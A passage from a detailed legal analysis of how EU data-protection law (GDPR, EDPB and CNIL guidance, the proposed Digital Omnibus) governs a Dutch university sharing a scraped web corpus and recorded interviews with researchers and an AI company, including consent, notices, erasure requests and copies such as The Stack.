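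That reading is too generous for an open release. The measures are meant to prevent dissemination, but the publisher has chosen to disseminate the corpus when it could have kept the text or restricted access. The argument is stronger if the holder gives a filtered copy to one developer who commits to carrying out the remaining measures and deleting whatever the holder later reports. Even then, the EDPB has not said that *GC and Others* covers suppliers. Researchers may also be able to rely on the research exception in Article 9, which depends on national law.

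### Penalties for publishing scraped data

In January 2022, the Belgian data-protection authority fined EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, €2,700 and one of its researchers €1,200 in a case about a published dataset. The organisation had analysed tweets about the Benalla affair, a French political scandal, and classified some of the accounts by political leaning. Spreadsheets with the raw, unpseudonymised data then appeared online. They included profile information that could reveal details such as religion or sexual orientation.

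The fines were small, but the case resembles what many academics do when they publish their data with a paper. Although the Twitter users had made their profiles public, the authority still applied the GDPR to the copies. It distinguished the study from the release of the raw files, which called for at least pseudonymisation. Replacing the account names would have let other researchers check most of the analysis, though searching for a tweet's wording might still have revealed its author.

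In December 2024 the CNIL fined KASPR €240,000. The company sold access to a database of contact details, many of them collected from LinkedIn, including those of users who had restricted who could see them. A contact database is much more intrusive than a corpus of running text, and its customers want to find particular people, but the CNIL's attention to privacy settings is relevant to corpora too. A holder that collects text from behind a login, or against a user's settings, has very little chance of showing that the user expected it.

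### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c would state that controllers may pursue the development and operation of AI as a legitimate interest. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes an exception where EU or national law explicitly requires consent. The proposed safeguards include data minimisation, more transparency and an unconditional right to object.

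A second amendment would add an exception to Article 9 for special-category data left in AI training data. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), developers would first have to avoid collecting such data and then erase any they found. If erasure took disproportionate effort, they would have to protect the data and keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties.

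Supporters in industry want one EU-wide rule on AI training instead of differing national interpretations. Several lawyers doubt that Article 88c would achieve much. Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, whose article beck-live summarises, conclude that the provision essentially confirms existing law. According to ztfr.eu, it also leaves the balancing test in place. The EDPB and EDPS consider Article 88c unnecessary because *Opinion 28/2024* already accepts legitimate interests in some cases. They welcome the exception for residual sensitive data but want a clearer scope and safeguards throughout the system's life. According to PPC Land, they also found it unclear how the unconditional right to object would work, and proposed moving it to Article 21, which contains the existing right to object.

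The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They kept the idea and renumbered it Article 88bis. According to KIberblick, their text also applies safeguards and the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Special-category data may be present only incidentally, and a company that finds any must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

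Ministers defend the package on economic grounds. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne expects it to reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Opposition comes from business as well as campaigners. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without prior consent.

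The sharpest criticism comes from noyb, the privacy organisation led by Max Schrems. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The organisation argues that the law would automatically treat a company's use of personal data for AI as an overriding legitimate interest, even if people entered the data decades ago and never dealt with the company. It expects large US firms to benefit most because they hold the most data. It also dismisses the added safeguards because the duties in Articles 21 and 24 already exist.

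KIberblick disagrees about the central point, arguing that the balancing test is part of Article 6(1)(f), so a clause that refers to that provision includes the test. This seems the better reading, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention Article 6(1)(f). But noyb's fear is reasonable in practice, because once legislators have named AI development as a legitimate interest, a developer will argue that the legislators have already done much of the balancing, and some courts may accept this. noyb is right about the safeguards where processing relies on legitimate interests, because people can already object to such processing. The Council's version would add protection only for processing on other grounds, such as consent.

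Reports also differ on how Germany voted. noyb says that the Council approved the text with German support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both accounts could be true if Germany supported the AI clause but rejected the package for other reasons. KIberblick reports that the German government mainly objected to weak protection for trade secrets.

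Parliament must agree on its own position before negotiations between the institutions can start, and its target of February 2027 may be optimistic. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October.

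### Whether publishing a corpus would count as developing AI

A corpus holder would need to know whether the new article covers it. A foundation that publishes a corpus but never trains a model is not developing AI in the ordinary sense, unlike a developer that crawls the web for its own model.

The foundation could reply that Article 6(1)(f) includes the interests of third parties, and that its users are developing AI even if the foundation itself is not. This argument is strongest when the recipient is a named developer. The Council's wording, quoted by noyb, "in the context of AI", would also help, because supplying training text surely happens in that context. An open download is harder to justify this way, because some users will train models, but others will study spelling, and a few may look for information about a former partner.

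Oddly, the new article would cover the US company's project but not the Canadians', because the Canadians are studying syntax, not building an AI system. They would have to rely on the research rules. The university could not use the new article for work that is part of its public task, since the ban on public authorities using legitimate interests would presumably still apply.

The exception for special-category data would help a publisher even less. It is meant to keep residual sensitive data away from third parties, and a publisher gives its whole corpus to third parties. The publisher could argue that the duty begins only when it finds such data, and that it has deleted all it could find. That argument may protect a careful publisher from blame for a diagnosis its filters missed, but it is a weak basis for releasing 10 million pages when the publisher knows that many diagnoses must remain.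 The final wording could settle the matter, but the versions described so far would benefit developers who keep their data in house much more than those who share them.

### The university's two requests

The university can probably give the Canadian linguists a copy under its public task. Their purpose is compatible with research on Dutch, and they can work with names masked. The remaining sensitive data would have to fall under the research exception.

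To share the text with the US company, the university would most likely have to rely on legitimate interests. It could cite the company's interest in building a Dutch assistant, publish its list of sites, accept objections before release and require the company to protect the text. These steps might be enough to pass the balancing test if the university could also show that the new purpose is compatible with the one for which it crawled the pages. It would still have no secure exception for the special-category data, because the EDPB wrote its version of *GC and Others* for developers.

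Under current law, the university should therefore refuse to give the company the full corpus. It could offer a smaller one of government information, product manuals and other pages that seldom mention people. The company may be dissatisfied at losing the forum posts and personal blogs from which a model learns informal Dutch, but those pages also contain the most information about people's health problems, quarrels and political opinions.

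## Sharing recorded speech on consent or under the research rules

Consent is a realistic legal basis for sharing the recorded speech. The university has never dealt with the people in its web text, but each of its 600 speakers signed a form, and it can still write to many of them and ask before it shares their interviews. However, a signature from 2017 may not count as consent under the GDPR, and agreement to "linguistic research" may not cover what the two applicants want to do.

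### Two kinds of consent

Researchers collect signatures because research ethics requires people to agree before they take part in a study, and because consent may also be the legal basis for handling their data. A public university may instead rely on its public task for the data and ask for a signature only because its ethics committee wants one. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), adopted as a consultation draft in April, warn that ethics consent does not always meet the GDPR's standard, especially for special-category data.

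When a speaker changes her mind, the effect depends on the university's legal basis for using her data. If the basis is consent, her withdrawal removes it. If the university relies on its public task, she can leave the study under the ethics rules and object to the use of her data, but the university may sometimes refuse the objection. In *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026) ask for the final guidelines to use separate terms, "GDPR consent" and "ethical consent", because the consequences differ.

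According to the EDPB, a controller that uses consent as a safeguard has to keep to what the person agreed to, even if it relies on a different legal basis. The university therefore cannot ignore the words "linguistic research" on its ethics form because they were only meant for an ethics committee.

### What a form has to cover

GDPR consent is valid only if the speaker gives it freely, for a specific purpose, knowing who will use the data and why, and by a clear action such as signing. For special-category data, it must also be explicit. A student may not feel free to refuse the lecturer who marks her essays. Paying speakers for lost working hours does not normally make their consent less free, but the EDPB has doubts about payments that make up a significant part of someone's income. The consent request must also be clearly distinct from the rest of the form, so that a speaker who agrees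 to an interview does not unknowingly agree to everything else.

The table paraphrases two invented forms.

| Subject | Form that does not permit sharing | Form that permits sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | "Our researchers" will study the recording | Other universities may receive it; a web page lists them |
| Commercial use | Not mentioned | A separate yes-or-no question about companies |
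| Model training | Not mentioned | A separate question, which explains that software will learn from the speaker's words or voice |
| Countries | Not mentioned | Names the countries outside Europe and the risks of sending data there |
| Duration | Not mentioned | 15 years, followed by deletion |
| Withdrawal | The speaker may stop the interview at any time | Gives a contact address and explains which copies the university can no longer delete |

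The separate questions let a speaker help linguists without helping a software company. Recipients are harder to specify, because a university seldom knows in advance who will ask for a corpus. Under the EDPB's 2020 general guidelines on consent, a form should name every organisation that will rely on the original consent. The 2026 draft is more flexible and lets several controllers rely on one consent in certain cases.

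### What withdrawal can still achieve

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. After a withdrawal, the university must stop using the interview and delete or anonymise it, unless another legal basis justifies keeping it. Anything the university lawfully did with the interview before the withdrawal remains lawful. Sant and colleagues add that withdrawal does not automatically require researchers to retract published findings or recalculate anonymous totals.

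If a speaker withdraws consent, a recipient that has signed an agreement can delete its copy, but the university cannot control copies that were openly downloaded or models already trained on the interview. Speakers should know this before they consent.

Open archives make the problem worse. Another academic reply to the consultation, also called *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, points out that funders and journals require researchers to preserve the exact dataset behind a paper, often in an archive such as Zenodo where it cannot be changed. Deleting one participant's data would then prevent others from reproducing the result. The reply asks the EDPB to accept limits on erasure in such cases. For interviews, the university can more simply put anonymous measurements in the open archive and keep the recordings where it can delete them. Anyone who repeats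 the analysis after a withdrawal would have one speaker fewer, which seldom matters in a group of 600.

### Consent to a field of research

Researchers often cannot describe future projects when they record someone. The EDPB therefore accepts *broad consent*, which covers an area of research instead of a single project. "Scientific research" alone is too vague, but the EDPB accepts medical research in oncology and sociological research in criminology as specific enough. "Linguistic research" seems about as specific as these.

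Broad consent requires extra safeguards to make up for its vagueness. The controller should publish details of each project as it begins and offer updates, for instance through a newsletter. It should also consider an oversight body or an expiry date. In one of the EDPB's examples, a network of university hospitals lists every project online, has an ethics committee approve each one, and collects patients' data for five years before asking for their consent again. If the Dutch university has not contacted its speakers since 2018, its broadly worded consent lacks these safeguards.

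Before each project, the controller also has to check that it fits the field participants agreed to and what they would reasonably expect. A study of word order would fit, but a program that detects Parkinson's disease from speech probably would not, even with a linguist on the team. The controller would then need *dynamic consent*, which means asking participants about each new project as its purpose becomes known.

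Academics who answered the consultation mostly prefer broad consent. The reply that raised the problem with Zenodo also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people stop answering repeated requests and those who still answer may not be typical. It recommends strong broad consent at the start, with independent oversight. Sant and colleagues fear that the duty to publish updates could in effect turn broad consent into dynamic consent. TMF (2026), a German network for medical research, objects that the EDPB has merely found a compromise between two opposed readings of the law. It would prefer the authorities to admit that they are undecided.

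### What counts as scientific research

The GDPR treats scientific research more leniently than most other purposes, so a company has a reason to describe its work as research. Under Recital 159, the term is broad and includes privately funded research and "technological development and demonstration". The EDPB proposes six factors for deciding whether a project qualifies. The table applies them to the two applicants, assuming that the Canadian study is an ordinary academic project and the US company simply wants to train its assistant.

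| Factor | Canadian study of Dutch syntax | US company's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Research plan with a question or hypothesis | Systematic testing, but perhaps no research question |
| Ethical standards | Review by the university's ethics board | Perhaps no ethics review |
| Verifiable and transparent results | Peer-reviewed article | Results may stay inside the company |
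| Autonomy and independence | Qualified linguists choose questions and methods | Qualified engineers, but managers set the goal |
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Yes | Mainly a better product |
| Potential to add knowledge or apply it in new ways | Yes | Possible |

A project that meets all six factors is presumed to be research. If it meets fewer, the controller has to justify calling it research. The Canadians should have little difficulty, but the company would struggle to explain why training a product is more than ordinary development.

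Companies can still do research. In another of the EDPB's examples, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university department. A foundation funds the project on condition that the team uses established methods, undergoes ethics review and publishes its results. The EDPB counts the project as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. By contrast, a retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing is not doing research.

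If the start-up in the example learns from its study how to reduce bias, it can apply that finding to its product. Putting the study's recordings into the training data of a commercial model seems different, because the company would then be using personal data for a new purpose. The EDPB requires the ordinary compatibility test when data collected for research are reused for another purpose. It is less clear what happens if the company sells the model it trained for the study, since that model is itself a result of the research.

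Some respondents think the EDPB should not define research at all. Sant and colleagues argue that factors such as social benefit and the researchers' qualifications could let regulators judge a study's merit, which would endanger exploratory and qualitative work. The reply on consent fatigue stresses how much the humanities differ from the natural sciences and proposes that peer reviewers decide what is novel. CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, argues that EU law already defines research broadly. The concern about the humanities is reasonable, since an oral historian may have neither a hypothesis nor a foreseeable benefit, but the EDPB accepts a stated objective in place of a hypothesis for exploratory work. Without some test, almost any company could present model training as research.

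The research rules can also apply to a language archive. The EDPB treats running a research database as research if the operator's conditions reflect the six factors, for instance by admitting only qualified researchers with an approved plan. An archive that lets anyone download recordings for any purpose would find it hard to show that its conditions reflect those factors.

### What the research rules allow

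The presumption that later research is compatible with the original purpose also covers sharing. When one controller gives data to another for the recipient's own research, neither has to carry out the compatibility test. This helps the Canadian university, but it helps the US company only if the company's project is research.

Both controllers still need a legal basis. The EDPB wants controllers to check that the original basis suits the new use, and it expects consent often to fail this check because people consented to something specific. The EDPB's critics have a strong textual argument in Recital 50, which lets a compatible use rest on the original basis. TMF complains that the draft largely ignores the recital, and Sant and colleagues ask what the check adds once the law presumes compatibility. However, a recital cannot override an article, and a speaker who agreed to one study has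 not agreed to every later one. The cautious course is to follow the EDPB until a court decides.

Article 89 requires safeguards in return for these advantages. Researchers must use anonymous data if that is enough for their purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data where possible. The EDPB allows directly identifiable data only where strictly necessary, and a phonetician may need the original voices. The holder can add other safeguards from the EDPB's list, such as ethics review, a ban on onward sharing or a secure processing environment.

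The research rules also limit two of the speakers' rights. A controller can refuse to erase data if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB expects this to be rare in large datasets and more likely when each person matters to the result. Erasing one speaker's data would seldom damage a study of Dutch syntax with 600 speakers, but it might damage a study of an island dialect that has only three speakers left.

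A controller can refuse an objection if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. It must still consider the person's circumstances, for example that she is related to one of the researchers and could be recognised. These limits on the right to object do not allow the university to keep using an interview after consent has ended, because it would still need a legal basis.

### How the answer differs between the Netherlands and Finland

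The Dutch act that implements the GDPR attaches four conditions to the research exception for special-category data: the data must be necessary for the research, the research must serve a public interest, asking for explicit consent must be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and safeguards must prevent disproportionate harm to people's privacy.

Finland's Data Protection Act lifts the ban for scientific research. It requires protective measures, but researchers do not have to show that they could not ask for consent. The University of Helsinki cites this provision, together with its public task, in a privacy notice for a study that records speech, gestures and gaze. A Finnish university with the same 600 interviews could therefore give researchers the passages about health or religion without first writing to the speakers, whereas the Dutch university has to explain why it did not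 ask for their consent.

The two countries also restrict people's rights differently. Dutch research institutions can set aside the rights of access, correction and restriction if they ensure that the data are used only for research or statistics. Finnish law also allows exceptions to the right to object, but researchers need a research plan and a responsible person. If they use special-category data, they must normally send an impact assessment to the data-protection ombudsman 30 days before they start.

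The EDPB names several such laws but does not analyse them. The reply on consent fatigue calls this a missed opportunity, because international projects have to compare national laws and small countries may lack the expertise to write good laws. Sant and colleagues ask how to tell which country's conditions apply when the partners, the data and the computers are in different countries. A corpus holder can at least start with the law of its own country, since that governs its decision to release the recordings.

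### Donate Speech, a corpus planned for sharing

Finland's Donate Speech campaign (*Lahjoita puhetta*) avoided many of these problems by planning for commercial use from the start. The organisers, the University of Helsinki, the public broadcaster Yle and the state development company Vake, wanted 10,000 hours of everyday Finnish for both academic and commercial use (Lindén, Jauhiainen and colleagues, 2022, *Donate Speech*). Yle advertised the campaign with comic broadcasts from the summer of 2020, and people used a browser or an app to record themselves talking about topics such as a beloved pet or what makes them angry.

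More than 25,000 people donated over 220,000 recordings, totalling roughly 4,000 hours. The Language Bank of Finland's *Donate Speech (Lahjoita puhetta)* page gives a lower figure, "more than 3000 hours", and a closing date of 6 March 2024 for the campaign. Most recordings lasted between ten seconds and three minutes. Among donors who gave background information, over 70% were women and about 62% had a higher education, so the corpus does not represent all Finns equally.

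The organisers chose legitimate interests as their legal basis. They considered the public-interest basis too restrictive because companies would also use the recordings for product development. They rejected consent as impractical because it has to be specific and donors could withdraw it at any time. After completing the Finnish authority's six-step balancing test and an impact assessment, they concluded that the remaining risk was not high.

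Before recording, donors saw a short page about the campaign and the organisations behind it. There, the organisers stated that taking part was voluntary, and asked donors not to reveal other people's personal data and to assign any rights in their speech as far as necessary. Donors had to accept these terms, but accepting them was not GDPR consent. A longer privacy policy covered the purpose, the legal basis, possible recipients, the storage period and the donors' rights. Each donor also received a long random code for requesting deletion. This means the organisers don't need to store names, but someone who loses the code may find it hard to have their recordings removed.

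One weakness is that the organisers intended not to collect special-category data and planned to ask for explicit consent only if that changed. Over thousands of hours of casual speech, some people will have mentioned an illness or their religion, whatever the instructions were. The Court of Justice reads Article 9 broadly, so the organisers' intention not to collect such data is a weak basis for passing those recordings to companies.

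Academic researchers can use the recordings free of charge. Under the Language Bank's *Resource-specific data protection terms and conditions (puhelahjat)*, they may use the recordings only for an approved research plan and need a specific licence to process them outside the European Economic Area. The University of Eastern Finland (2023) is adapting a speech recogniser to children's voices to help assess speech disorders. MaiNLP, a research group at a public university in Bavaria, is studying how dialect affects language software. Each recipient is a separate controller and chooses its own legal basis. The organisers collected the recordings on the basis of legitimate interests, but both research groups rely on the public interest, the Bavarian group under Bavarian law.

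Companies pay a fee for a licence that lasts ten years. The *General Terms of Speech Material Use (commercial use)* allows them to develop speech applications but not to publish the recordings, pass them to a sister company or try to identify anyone. When the licence ends, a company must delete the recordings, but it may keep its models if nobody can restore the speech, the personal data or the speakers' voices from them. If the Language Bank issues a new version without a donor's recordings, every user must replace the old version. The Language Bank's *Privacy Notice or Controller's record of processing activities* explains that companies must also publish what they do with the data and on which legal basis.

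### Old interviews on narrow forms

Finland also has large dialect collections from the 1960s and 1970s, but companies have only limited access to them. Lindén and colleagues report that renegotiating the terms is often not feasible once the recordings have been collected and licensed. The Dutch university is in a better position because its interviews are only eight to ten years old.

The Canadians' study fits "linguistic research", but the speakers may not have expected a university overseas to receive their interviews. The old signatures also probably don't count as explicit consent to sharing what people said about their health or religion. The university could instead rely on its public task and use the Dutch research exception for the sensitive passages. But that exception still requires asking the speakers for consent unless this would take disproportionate effort, and sending 600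 letters is hardly disproportionate for a university that has their names.

Suppose the letters reach 420 speakers, of whom 300 agree, 40 refuse and 80 never reply. The university can share the 300 interviews and should leave out the 40. It can probably rely on the exception for the 180 speakers it could not find, provided that it searched properly. The Canadians would then receive transcripts of 480 interviews, or about 320 hours of speech. The 80 speakers who never replied are the hardest group, because they have not consented but the university was able to ask them. It would be safest to send them a reminder and leave out anyone who still does not agree.

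Some of the missing speakers will have died. The GDPR does not protect the dead, but their interviews may describe living relatives. A living speaker who describes her mother's illness also cannot consent on her mother's behalf. If the Canadians need such a passage, the university must rely on the research exception for the mother's data. It can more easily argue that asking her is impossible, since it has no address for her and a letter might reveal what her daughter said.

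The US company's plan goes beyond anything the speakers agreed to. Legitimate interests would be a much weaker basis here than in Finland, where donors could read about commercial use before they spoke. It would also not solve the problem of special-category data. The university should withhold the interviews from the company unless speakers give new, explicit consent. It could ask a separate question about commercial model training in the same letter, then share only the transcripts of those who say yes, without the passages about other people. If the company instead proposed a study of how well language models understand Dutch dialects, with ethics review and published results, the university could treat the request like the Canadians' and limit the data to that study.

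## Informing people and acting on their objections after release

The university can write to most of its 600 speakers, but it has no list of the people who appear in its web pages, and few of those people will know that the corpus exists. People cannot object to a corpus they have never heard of, so the GDPR requires controllers to inform them. Article 13 covers data that a controller collects from the person concerned, such as a speaker's account of her own life. Article 14 covers data from any other source, including nearly everything in a crawl and what the speaker said about her mother.

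Under Article 14, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the controller must inform people within a month of obtaining their data, and no later than the first disclosure if it plans to pass the data on. The university crawled its pages in 2025. If it has published nothing about them since, it is already late, and it should at least publish a notice before it sends anyone a copy.

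### When a public notice is enough

Under Article 14(5)(b), a controller need not inform people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The provision mentions scientific research in particular, and the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines warn other controllers not to rely on it routinely. The controller has to weigh the effort of contacting people against the effect on them of not being informed. Relevant factors are the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards, and the EDPB applies them to the dataset as a whole, not to each piece of data.

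In the EDPB's Example 2, a developer collects a very large amount of text from social media, forums and other sources, some of it 20 years old. The text contains no direct identifiers but may concern millions of people, and the developer has no contact with them on the sites it collects from. The developer may inform people through a notice on its website instead of writing to everyone. It also takes protective measures, such as leaving out pages that identify people directly.

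In Example 3, a developer wants to train an existing language model further on discussions from the last two years among a closed group of 5,000 users. The data include each user's full name, e-mail address and participant number. The developer must inform all 5,000 users individually, which takes little effort because the dataset includes their e-mail addresses.

The university's crawl is closer to Example 2 in size and variety, but it contains names. Under the CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026), a large volume of data does not by itself excuse a controller from contacting people, and directly identifying data call for a case-by-case assessment. The university's filter will also have found many e-mail addresses, but the address on a page may belong to the site's operator rather than the person the page describes, and a mass mailing would use the details that the university wants to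 mask. A public notice is probably enough for most of the corpus.

If the university had crawled only a forum like the one in Example 3, it would have to write to every member, but an assessment of the whole dataset might excuse it from doing so when the forum is one of 40,000 sites. Adding unrelated pages should not weaken the members' protection, but the draft does not discuss this case. The university could avoid the question by deleting such a forum from the dataset or asking its operator to message the members.

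Interview participants also need new information. The EDPB (2026) says in its draft research guidelines that controllers must tell participants about new research partners they would not reasonably expect, especially partners outside Europe. Article 13 has no exception for disproportionate effort, but the EDPB accepts indirect notice, such as through a website or local newspaper, for people whom the controller cannot reach with reasonable effort.

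The university may not have to inform relatives mentioned in the interviews if an Article 14 exception applies. In an EDPB example, researchers who interview possible victims of domestic violence do not inform the alleged perpetrators, because doing so could endanger the victims and a statutory duty of secrecy forbids it. An ordinary promise of confidentiality to a speaker would not create such a statutory duty.

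### What the notice must contain

A public notice should contain what Article 14 would require in a letter:

- the controller's name and contact details, and those of its data-protection officer and EU representative, if it has them
- the purposes and legal basis, including the interest pursued if the basis is legitimate interests
- the categories of personal data
- the recipients or categories of recipients
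- any planned transfer outside the European Economic Area and its safeguards
- the storage period, or the criteria for setting it
- people's rights, including the right to complain to an authority and to withdraw any consent
- the sources, and whether they are public
- any automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

For scraped data, the EDPB also asks for the "crawler's characteristics" but does not define them. A useful notice would give the name under which the crawler visited sites, the dates of the crawl and whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt.

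The authorities differ on how precisely to describe the sources. The EDPB wants a list that is as complete as possible, with an explanation of what is missing and why. The CNIL generally accepts categories of sites, or a few typical names, when there are many sources. Both recommend publishing web addresses and collection dates where possible. The university already has its list of 40,000 sites and should publish it in searchable form. Some of the ten million page addresses will contain people's names, so a form that checks one address at a time would be safer than a downloadable list.

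The notice should also explain whether the university can find people in the corpus and what information they can send to help it do so. The CNIL suggests putting the controller's identity, the purposes and people's rights first, with the details on a further page.

Few people will visit a university's website to see whether it has copied their old forum posts. The university could reach more of them by asking the operators of the largest forums to post a link to its notice. For particularly sensitive data, the CNIL recommends leaving a reasonable time between the notice and any training, because an objection is much easier to act on before a model has been trained on the text.

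### Handling a request

Suppose the midwife from the web corpus reads the notice and asks the university to remove her post about her allergy. The university has deleted her username, and a search for "midwife" returns thousands of pages.

Under Article 11, the university does not have to keep or collect identifying details just to answer such requests. If it can show that it cannot identify her, it must tell her so if possible. Her rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction and portability then do not apply unless she supplies information that identifies her. Article 11 does not mention the right to object, but Article 12 allows the university to refuse an objection too if it shows that it cannot identify her.

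The midwife can probably solve the problem by sending the address of the page. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) suggests that developers index a scraped corpus by web address, as Common Crawl does, so that they can find such pages. She could also send her old username. The university may ask her to prove that the post is hers only if it has reasonable doubts, and it may use what she sends only to handle her request. It should then search the corpus for a distinctive sentence from the post, in case other pages copied it.

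What happens next depends on what she wants.

**Access.** She can obtain a copy of her data, including any labels that annotators added, and whatever the university knows about where the data came from. The university has to protect other people in the copy, for example by removing replies that reveal something about their authors. She can also ask who received the data. The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), an earlier draft of its advice, cites a Court of Justice ruling (case C-154/21) that entitles people to the recipients' names. A holder that cannot identify the recipients, as with an open download, may give categories instead. Holders therefore have less to disclose if they keep no records, which is a poor incentive. The CNIL recommended recording who accesses widely shared datasets.

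Under Article 21, if the university relies on its public task or legitimate interests, she can object for reasons related to her own situation, such as the risk that her patients could recognise her. The university must then stop using the post unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, or unless the narrower rule for research in the public interest applies. It would struggle to show that a study of Dutch needs one particular page out of ten million. While the university considers her objection, she can require it under Article 18 to do little more than store the post, so it should leave the post out of any new copies.

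Article 17 gives her a right to erasure if her objection succeeds, if she withdraws the consent the processing depends on, or if the university has processed the data unlawfully. Her diagnosis is health data, so the university also needs an Article 9 exception to keep it.

A refusal is easier to defend if the research depends on the exact record. In one of the EDPB's examples, an institute studies the history of an open-source program. A developer who has changed his first name asks the institute to delete an old entry. The institute refuses because its research must show who worked on the software at each point in time.

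The university can extend the one-month deadline by two months if the complexity and number of requests require it. It must tell her about the delay, or explain a refusal, within the first month. Authorities enforce these rights. According to the CNIL's *Rights of individuals*, the authority fined the company EXTIA €300,000 in July 2026 for breaches that included the right to erasure, although the case did not concern a corpus.

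### Publishing a corrected version

If the request succeeds, the university deletes the post from its master copy, along with duplicates and any files derived from it. It also needs a way to stop the next crawl from adding the post again, such as a private list of excluded addresses. It then publishes the corpus under a new version number.

Releasing a new version of the corpus can draw attention to what the university has removed, because anyone with both versions can compare them by computer and read the pages that people wanted deleted. Combining removals with other corrections makes them less conspicuous but does not hide the text. The public list of changes should give the number of pages removed, but no names or reasons.

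Article 19 also requires the university to tell the recipients about the erasure. If the university made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants them to erase links to the data and copies of it. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and its cost.

A message to recipients should identify the page by a permanent document number so that it does not repeat the sensitive information. Sending the message does not delete the recipients' copies. A recipient subject to the GDPR has to assess its own duties as a controller. A recipient outside the GDPR may have no duty to act unless it has agreed to by contract.

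### Copies that the holder cannot reach

These steps depend on knowing where the copies are. If the university allowed anonymous downloads, it could announce the deletion on the download page but could not tell whether anyone had read it. The CNIL recommends logging downloads or providing access through a programming interface, which lets a user's program request data from the holder's computer. A log of names and e-mail addresses is itself personal data, so the university would have to protect it and eventually delete it.

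Someone may also upload a copy, or mirror, to another site. A mirror has its own users, whom the original holder does not know. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, hosts a third-party copy of its own page for The Stack v3, a large corpus of computer code. That copy recorded 40 downloads in one month. Deleting a file from the official version would not delete it from such a copy.

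Derived datasets are harder to correct. Suppose the Canadian linguists split the pages into sentences, label the grammar and discard the page addresses. They could then act on a message about page 4,318,207 only if they had kept the document number with every sentence. If they had translated the post, a search for the original Dutch wording would also fail.

A holder also cannot remove a page from a model already trained on it. The CNIL considers retraining without the data the most effective remedy, and suggests filtering the model's output where retraining would be disproportionate. It recommends general filters for personal data over a blacklist of people who objected, which could help an attacker identify them.

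Two of the CNIL's examples suggest when a developer may refuse a person's objection. A developer may in principle refuse to retrain an expensive language model for a public figure who wants to be removed from it, if the model correctly describes that person's public role. But if an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of an ordinary customer's claim, the developer must in principle offer a solution. In both cases, the person has to contact the developer, and she may not know who that is if the data came through someone else's corpus.

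### Following data from one model to the next

If someone publishes a model trained on a dataset that contains personal data, another developer may build a second model from it, and a third may follow. Each could retain some of the data. The CNIL has built a tool to trace these connections. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) describes how the tool constructs a family tree of the models from a public table of the models and datasets on Hugging Face.

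The CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte* distinguishes four ways of making a new model from an old one. A developer can train it further on new data, store its numerical values less precisely to save memory, add a small set of adjustments, or merge it with another model. Hugging Face had about two million models in September 2025, too many for anyone to trace these links by hand.

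The CNIL released the tool, Genmod, in November 2025. Its August 2026 version updates the data weekly, and the CNIL reports that a search without a depth limit takes about 20 seconds on average. People who find their data in one model can use Genmod to look for that model's ancestors and descendants.

A family link shows only that a model may have retained the data, and someone still has to test the model. Genmod also relies on public information from Hugging Face, so it would not show any private model the US company trained on the university's pages. It is most useful for open models whose makers state what data they used, and these are already easier to investigate than private ones.

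### What working opt-out systems achieve

The research project BigCode has made one of the best-documented attempts to remove material from a corpus that other people have already downloaded. It built the corpus, The Stack, from public code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. Code often contains personal data, such as a programmer's name or e-mail address.

Programmers can use a tool called "Am I in The Stack?" to check whether BigCode's corpus, The Stack, contains their code. According to The Turing Way, a handbook on open research, the tool generates a removal request for the repositories (collections of code) they choose to withdraw. BigCode's paper *The Stack* reports that the project stores approved requests so that the same code does not return in a later version, and that it planned to update the corpus every three months. A quarterly update would be too slow as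 the only response to a GDPR request, but a corpus holder can delete the data from the master copy immediately and publish the next full version later.

People whose personal data are in code cannot always have that code removed from a corpus. In the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS software project wanted to withdraw contributions but could not act for the organisation that owned the repositories. Accepting requests only from the owner may make sense for managing a repository, but under the GDPR the right to seek removal of personal data belongs to the person the data concern. A corpus holder therefore needs a separate way to handle requests from people who do not control the original site.

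BigCode also tries to keep downloaded copies of The Stack up to date. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack*, users agree to replace their copy with the most recent usable version and to pass on the same terms if they share it. If BigCode could no longer maintain the corpus, it planned to stop distributing it in its current form and to further restrict its uses, including the training of new language models.

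People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. If users later replaced 90% of those copies, to take an illustrative figure, 5,020 old ones would remain. Some users will have downloaded the corpus more than once, but even good compliance leaves many old copies when a corpus is popular. It is also unclear whether the update rule covers models. A user named kiyono asked in *Queries for the latest usable version* whether developers would have to retrain a model whenever a new version appeared. The rule refers to a user's "own version of The Stack", which most naturally means the dataset.

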